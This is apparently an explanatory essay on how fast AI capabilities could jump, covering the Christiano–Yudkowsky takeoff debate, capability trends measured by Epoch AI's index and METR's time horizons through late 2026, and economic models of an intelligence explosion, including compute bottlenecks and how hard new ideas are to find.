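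Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Yudkowsky went through almost line by line in a written exchange in 2021. Christiano argues that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering ability, and that a process can improve smoothly on the thing it selects for while other traits change very fast. On his account, chimpanzees are useless at technology because evolution didn't select them for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects them to get the equivalent of a mediocre engineer long before a brilliant one.

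AI Impacts' second doubt is that humans may owe their success mostly to language and shared inventions, and much less to the individual brain. The group says it would take the argument more seriously if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental abilities, and that this explains our success better than culture does. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, saying that language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors but that AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

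Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's reply misses the point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it adds a few genes at a time, and the changes that made people better at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were also enough to let them build nuclear power stations. A small change to a chimpanzee-like design can therefore produce a huge range of abilities at once. AI researchers might find a similar change, whether or not they are looking for one.

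Christiano's principle is also less reassuring than it first seems, because by his own reasoning the abilities that developers don't train for are the most likely to change fast. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and usefulness is a by-product. Wei and colleagues note that nobody had explicitly included the emergent tasks in pretraining. Christiano's reply is strongest for abilities that companies measure and sell, such as coding, and weakest for those they never thought to test.

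The human case is also a single example, and GPT-3 offers a rough test of one version of it, in which greater size alone produces general intelligence. According to If Anyone Builds It, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. That increase is equivalent to multiplying by the ratio between chimpanzee and human brain sizes nearly four times. GPT-3 could do many things that GPT-2 could not, and Yudkowsky says a whole bunch of abilities seemed to click at once, but it did not become generally intelligent. Parameters are only loosely comparable to brain tissue, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI lacked more than size. AI Impacts similarly argues that if more hardware gave outsized gains, developers would have bought it early, leaving no cheap way to make a large jump by the time systems came close to human level.

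Neither man expects a slow transition. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's evolution argument, notes that his continuous takeoff would still be much faster than any mainstream forecast predicts.

### One missing ingredient

If size was not enough, something else may be missing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an ability that depends on several skills can look emergent even though every skill improves smoothly, because its success rate is roughly the product of the success rates of those skills. If a job needs six skills, and a system is 90% reliable at five of them and 5% reliable at the sixth, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If the sixth skill also reaches 90%, the system succeeds about 53% of the time. The jump is this large because the other five skills were already reliable.

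Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that long-term memory and continual learning may be such a gap in today's AI, and that a system might "click" once someone fills it, though they say there could be a dozen other candidates. They also think the effect could be larger than simple multiplication allows, and compare it with a nuclear reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If a reaction begins with a million neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, there are about 22 billion. Yudkowsky uses these two figures for AI that improves itself, but learning on the job could work the same way if each lesson made the next one easier.

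Christiano answers that "we will probably have a slightly worse AI" before an incredibly intelligent one. The first system to learn on the job would presumably learn slowly and forget a lot, and companies would sell it anyway. He also doubts that technology usually advances through a single secret ingredient, and asks people who expect one to name their best historical examples. If generality is as valuable as they believe, designers will accept a slow and expensive version as early as they can, so the first general systems will be weak.

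Yudkowsky names fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as examples of sudden jumps. He agrees that precursors always exist but denies that they have proportionate effects. For example, no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wrights built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He finds it plausible that the first general AI will have a cruder design than a chimpanzee's brain, but says it could also have abilities that no early human had, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

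Reasoning is the closest thing to a test of this dispute so far, and it partly supports each side. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 shows how much more one underlying model can do with an added ingredient. The jump in models' ability to add large numbers, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of emergence, is an even clearer case because it came when people prompted models to work step by step. But a worse version of reasoning came first. Wei and colleagues described step-by-step prompting in 2022, about two years before the first reasoning models, and at that time it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

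Even if results improve smoothly with effort, a jump in effort can produce a jump in results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes only that AI will not make large leaps "given continuous inputs" of computing power and research. Yudkowsky imagines a laboratory that gets an exciting result and then puts a hundred times more computing power into it. Companies with large data centres could do this quickly, because they could switch the machines that run today's models to a better method. AI Impacts thinks that such scaling can amplify a jump but is unlikely to start one, because a new program that spreads to a million machines normally replaces one that was only slightly worse.

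Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether precursors would noticeably affect the economy. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects output to stay close to its old trend until takeoff, because regulation and slow adoption will keep early systems from changing the economy much. He would therefore expect ordinary economic growth whether a sudden takeoff was near or powerful AI was still far away.

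### What an observer would see beforehand

A jump caused by compounding reliability gives the most warning. As the error rate per step falls, systems get further into long tasks before failing, and anyone who knows how many steps a task takes can estimate when success will become common. There is less warning if a system suddenly learns to correct itself, or if most failures have one cause and a developer removes it.

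When a harsh metric creates the jump, early signs of the ability are in data the metric leaves out, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer or its results on intermediate steps. To spot them before the score moves, an observer has to know which task to examine. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* proposes another approach, which is to give today's models extra training on a task and then look for early signs of the ability.

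Abrupt learning inside a model is harder to predict. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a growing share of training runs should succeed before success becomes normal, but an observer would need many runs to notice. Zhao and colleagues say that repeating the training of large models is far too expensive. Smaller models are more practical to check, since a few of them may learn the ability early by luck.

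Yudkowsky's version of the evolution argument predicts the least. Someone watching our ancestors' brains grow could not have told which size mattered. Christiano's version predicts clumsy general systems that people find useful and pay for. Such systems now exist, but Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that GPT-3 might be one, and he did not think it made human-level AI any less possible.

If a model lacks one ingredient, its abilities should be lopsided, and many of its different failures should have the same cause. Researchers can test this by supplying the ingredient themselves. When Baherwani and colleagues supplied the missing attention patterns by hand, the ability appeared. Researchers could likewise have a person act as a model's memory on a long project. A large improvement would mean that the other skills were already in place. This would not show how soon anyone will build a memory that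 works as well, or how long a poor version will last before a good one replaces it. That interval was about two years for step-by-step reasoning, and Yudkowsky thinks it could be an hour.

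## What capability trends show up to late 2026

If the arrival of reasoning models was a jump, it should show up in general measures of AI ability that go back well before 2024. Two public measures cover the period. The ECI pools results from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon is based on a single set of tasks that people have also attempted.

### How the two measures work

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. GPT-4 would score close to zero on many of today's hardest tests, and today's leading models get nearly everything right on the tests that once challenged it. The ECI addresses this by linking tests through the models they share. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, it can place A and C on the same scale even though they have no test in common.

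Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126 and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the other measure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of the people who succeed (a geometric mean) counts as the task's length. A model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

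P(success) = σ(β(ln H − ln t))

where t is the length of the task and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of H / 4^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model, a ratio of nearly eleven. If every step of a task carried the same independent risk of error, the ratio would be only about three. So a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest this. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

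A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't show that a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can check.

### The jump that came with reasoning models

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a metric combining individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened over time, and the most extreme was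 a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

The researchers judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

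Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Across the other three metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted progress best. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This combination of a jump and an acceleration is the closest thing to a measured step change in the general ability of AI systems.

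The jump itself was small. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In the data from September 2026, the line for reasoning models starts that day at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above the line for other models, at 132.6. At the old rate of about 6 points a year, that gap is roughly nine months of progress, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

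DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning version, R1, give a cleaner comparison. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. The 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap.

The steeper slope has added more to scores than the initial jump. The trend line for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, and by June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The initial jump accounts for less than five of those points. The first two record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each beat the previous best score by at least 6 points, but no later record-setter has improved on the previous best by more than 3.2 points.

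An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, dated the ECI's speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first public reasoning models. Reasoning could still be the cause, because a single line that bends but has no gap can fit a jump only by bending before it. The two separate lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so fitting a bent line to a jump would be expected to give an early date.

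The evidence for a jump is still inconclusive. On any one metric, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so a smooth acceleration could also explain much of the data. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power for each answer. Newer tests may also separate models more sharply, as Lewis suspects.

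The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. All three metrics that showed it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answers. A program can check WeirdML's answers too, but the researchers found no speed-up there, so being easy to check may not be enough. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the researchers could also have missed a real speed-up.

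### Task lengths up to November 2026

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jumps.

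Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the longer history in round numbers. GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 managed 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 managed 40 minutes in December 2024. METR later revised GPT-5's horizon to about three hours. The next results were so long that METR could barely measure them:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
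|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | up to more than 20 h | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | about 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | about 4 h |

Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and the interval for its horizon allows for anything from almost no progress in that time to a nearly fourteenfold increase. Lee reports that METR's David Rein urged people to take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally. One reason for the noise is that METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to measure its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which is that for long tasks, METR more often has only a guess at how long a person would take.

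The choice of method also affects estimates more when few tasks remain unsolved. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. However, when METR enlarged the task set and re-estimated 14 models in January, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The long-run rise in horizons is therefore much better established than the exact horizon of any recent model.

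In METR's larger update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on much longer tasks and on more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown from Opus 4.5's level to roughly 33 hours in ten months, so a working week by the autumn of 2026 is extremely fast progress but close to the recent trend. Agents do less well on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they complete 46% of research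 tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The models also did worse on judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and welcomed the move to more creative tests. These results fit Epoch AI's warning about work that is hard to check, but a poor result on a new test doesn't show that models are improving slowly at it.

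The ECI and the time horizon give similar rates of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation because both measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on tasks that a program can check.

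### Whether Mythos was a jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, and its hacking abilities made many people think that progress had suddenly sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an outside estimate that Mythos scored about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which was roughly on trend. But on Anthropic's own version of the index, which Todd guesses has more coding and agent tasks, Mythos amounted to about six months of progress in two.

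A commenter on Todd's post said that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which the outside estimate had only converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, much of the disagreement is about which trend to compare Mythos with. Opus 4.6 scored 155, so the rise to Mythos's 161 was about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But OpenAI had already released a model in March that scored 158.6, and its GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April. Epoch AI's trend line for April is at about 160. Mythos was therefore well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but only about a month ahead of the industry's trend.

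Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up. Second, Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate. Third, the model might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would make later progress faster as well. Fourth, AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible. He said an 80% time horizon of around six hours would confirm that Mythos was six months of progress in two.

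METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours. That is less than Todd's figure of six, but Opus 4.6 had managed only about one hour, so the horizon still doubled twice in about two months. If it normally doubles every four months, that was eight months of progress. The 80% horizon is also easier to measure here than the 50% horizon, because METR has more tasks of around four hours than of 16 or more. Mythos was therefore probably ahead of trend on long coding tasks, even though its general score was not.

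Later models should show whether Mythos was an isolated jump or an early point on a steeper trend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also included models that Anthropic had not released. It estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the unreleased models account for the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that an isolated jump no longer fits once these models are on the graph.

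A third reading combines a jump with a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, redraws METR's graph in several ways. After leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, he found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the points well. On this reading, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration is the jump itself. Epoch AI found the same pattern for reasoning models, and Grace noticed that jumps in older technologies tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. But this reading rests on only a handful of models, and a curve with both a jump and a new slope will usually fit better than a curve with only one of them.

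The causes are also uncertain. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause.

Unreleased models can also make public capability curves misleading, because these curves place a model at its release date, which may be months after the company first had it. If a company improves its models steadily but doesn't release some of them, the public will see a jump when the next one comes out. A real jump inside a company could also go unnoticed by everyone else for months. So far, OpenAI's internal progress doesn't seem much faster than the public trend. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют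 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's public data since late 2024.

### No mark for superintelligence

Neither scale has a point marked "superintelligence", or even "AGI". Epoch AI's line reaches 170 at the start of 2027 and, if it stays straight, would reach 200 in early 2029. A model at 200 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above MPT-30B, a weak model from 2023 that scored 100. Nobody knows what such a model could do. The index ranks models only against one another, so it has no human expert's score to compare against.

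The time horizon is measured in human working time, but extending the trend does not give a date for superintelligence. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow from a working week to ten years of one person's work, about 20,000 hours, in nine doublings, or three years. Even then, the model would succeed only half the time, and only on the kinds of task METR uses. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and it measures how long one person would need. The output of the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition has no obvious place on that scale.

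Both measures could also fail to show a leap in capability. The longest task in METR's earlier set took a person about 30 hours. A model able to do a week's work and one able to do a year's work could both have solved nearly every task in the set, and METR could not have told them apart. The ECI has the same problem with any model that gets almost everything right on every benchmark. Longer and harder tasks help, but someone has to write them and measure how long they take people. Without such tasks, a smooth curve is only weak evidence that there has been no leap among the most capable models.

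Some researchers nevertheless draw dramatic conclusions from recent trends. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She qualified the claim with "naively" and called for far more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of its study, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Even with all the data, researchers couldn't predict a date for superintelligence by extrapolating scores unless they knew which abilities come with which score.

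In November, OpenAI published another curve, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It plots log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Log-perplexity improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again in an unreleased model, though the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, reasoning models arrived and the ECI rose by 27 points, but log-perplexity hardly changed.

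## How AI that improves AI could produce a runaway gain

People have done most of the work behind the trends so far. If AI systems took over that work, each improvement in AI would also add to the research effort behind the next, and progress might speed up without a jump in spending or any single breakthrough. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends on whether the extra research from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

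### The feedback equation

The usual model of these effects comes from economics, where Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality AI can do on a given computer, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

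dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

The constant k sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they gain less than that, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

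growth rate = k · R^λ / A^β

If R stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Companies have avoided this so far by adding researchers and computers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and letting k absorb the constant, gives

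growth rate = k · A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop runs away only if r is above 1.

This example assumes β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. With λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, then 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and so on. The sum of this infinite series is 12 / (1 − 2^−0.2), or about 93 months, so the model diverges after about 7.7 years. With λ = 0.7, growth never stops, but the growth rate keeps falling because each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The doublings then take 12 months, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 and so on.

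| Gain in efficiency | Time with λ = 1.2 | Time with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 16 times | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| About 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 30 years |
| About 1 million times | 7.2 years | 273 years |
| About 1 billion times | 7.6 years | 2,200 years |

The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After two doublings, an observer would have to tell whether the second took 10.4 months or 14.8, and measures of software progress are much less precise than that. In the runaway case, the first thousandfold gain takes nearly six years, the next takes 17 months, and the one after that about four months.

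The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the model diverges after about 15 years instead of 7.7. These values may be more realistic, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1.

The model also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord says it predicts a labour explosion, in which the amount of AI work grows enormously. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent. The model leaves out that step, and a huge number of AI researchers, each about as able as a person, is not yet superintelligence in Good's sense.

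### Why no real system reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. A fixed stock of computers can do only so much, however good the software is, so r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this limit in its model, so progress slows again near it. The distance to the limit therefore determines how big the gain could be.

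Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think the limit is probably far above the first AI able to do all AI research. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives two main reasons. First, humans are presumably the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. Second, developers will probably train that first AI with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests training could become much more efficient.

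Ord identifies an obstacle that could come sooner. He calls the time from one AI system to its successor the generation time. If this time is fixed, only a limited number of rounds of improvement fit into any period, and a limited number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and growth would diverge even if each round added the same fixed amount. So growth can diverge only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

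In the example with λ = 1.2, the doubling time falls below two months after 13 doublings, about six and a half years in. If training a new model still took two months, each model would then have to deliver more than one doubling to keep growth on the curve. In the last two months before the divergence, a single model would have to deliver infinite growth.

Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could get shorter. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could make each run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. AI systems could also improve without long training runs, through changes such as better tools or instructions. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. By Ord's result, though, an explosion would require the runs to keep getting shorter, and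 testing whether a new system is better presumably takes some minimum time.

Growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A · log(A), which grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. So showing that growth stays finite does little to rule out a very rapid rise from AGI to superintelligence.

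### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research, before AI takes over the work. When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

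Epoch AI made more careful estimates for several kinds of software. For computer vision, it measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider the vision estimate of r the most relevant to leading AI systems, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the estimates because some improvements, such as making a model think faster, multiply the gains from better training, and because efficiency figures don't fully measure new abilities. Each adjustment might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

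Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because companies were also adding computers during the period, and some of the progress may have come from the extra computers rather than from the researchers. This range runs from half of 1 to twice 1, so it can't show whether the loop would run away. They still consider a runaway loop at least "decently likely".

The equation is also doubtful under such extreme conditions. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Jones developed his model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas in an explosion research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The post describes the evidence for a runaway loop as suggestive but highly uncertain.

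### Feedback through chips

Improving software is only one way for AI to add to its own research effort. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that many parts of AI development could form feedback loops, and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model feedback across software and hardware.

The same equation applies if AI also designs better chips while spending on chips stays constant. The number of AI researchers then depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar, and both grow as research continues. Software and hardware progress each contribute their own r to the growth of research effort, and the combined loop runs away if the two values add up to more than 1.

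Davidson estimates that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware, and was about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. With values anywhere near these, the combined hardware and software loop would run away even if software alone fell well short of doing so. But factories have to make the new chips and companies have to install them, so each round takes much longer than a software update. Hardware therefore makes progress more likely to accelerate eventually, but does less to make the change sudden.

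### A sudden gain without a runaway loop

Full automation could speed up research even before any feedback. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. The copies might not replace as many people, though. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

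Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to one or two months. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still grows 32-fold in 300 days. They very roughly compare this to a year of all AI progress today, including new chips and higher spending, except that it would start from a system already able to do AI research by itself. If r is 3 instead, the doublings take 30 days, 19, 12, 7.6 and so on, and the efficiency predicted by the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

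Whether a gain is sudden therefore depends on the initial pace of improvement as well as on r. The loop with λ = 1.2 was running away, but it took nearly six years to improve efficiency a thousandfold because its first doubling took a year. A slowing loop that starts at one doubling a month could cause far more disruption in its first year. The initial speed-up is also unlikely to arrive all at once, since AI will probably automate most research tasks before it can automate all of them.

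### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need computing power. A company with a million new AI researchers and no new computers would have far more ideas than it could try. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes this with a standard economic formula in which labour (L) and computing power (K) can only partly replace each other. With equal weights for the two, the formula is

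Y = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is for extra labour to make up for a lack of computers. At ρ = −0.2, one of the values the essay uses, a thousand times as much labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. If ρ is −1, the limit is only twice the original pace. More intelligent or faster-thinking researchers can't exceed the limit, because they count as additional labour in the formula.

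Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more experiments on the computers they already have. They could also learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And with so much labour available, AI researchers could check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

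This reply works only if small experiments are good enough. They were not for step-by-step prompting, which at first helped only very large models, so nobody would have discovered its value by testing small ones. If the most important ideas help only the largest models, and companies keep using efficiency gains to build better models at the same cost, then a full-scale test never gets cheaper. Eth and Davidson also concede that some past progress may have come from inventing algorithms for computing scales that nobody had worked at before. With a fixed stock of computers, that source of easy ideas would run out.

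### Harder ideas, scarce data and human tasks

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 blog post, Garicano and Imas, the economists who analysed Anthropic's acceleration, also estimated a model of self-improving AI. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and found that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

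This makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule it out, because every version of the model with β above zero already assumes that ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and doubles its own efficiency after two papers, so that the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need only six weeks, so progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If each doubling then keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

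An older sceptical argument is that the difficulty of improving AI rises very steeply. In 2018, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, even though computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing AI is like chess, the post argued, the intelligence of self-improving AI would grow only slightly faster than in a straight line. But the straight line depends on the rating scale, and nobody knows whether a rating point in chess corresponds to a fixed gain in research ability. Epoch AI used computing efficiency instead and estimated an r of 0.8 for chess programs, which is also too low for a runaway loop, but by a much smaller margin.

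The loop could also stall if some of the work still needs people. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth accelerates indefinitely only if invention is fully automated. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part, growth settles at a steady rate, because the human part limits the overall speed. If AI does 95% of a project instantly and people need as long as before for the rest, the project goes 20 times as fast. At 99% it goes 100 times as fast, but making AI better at that 99% can't speed the project up any further.

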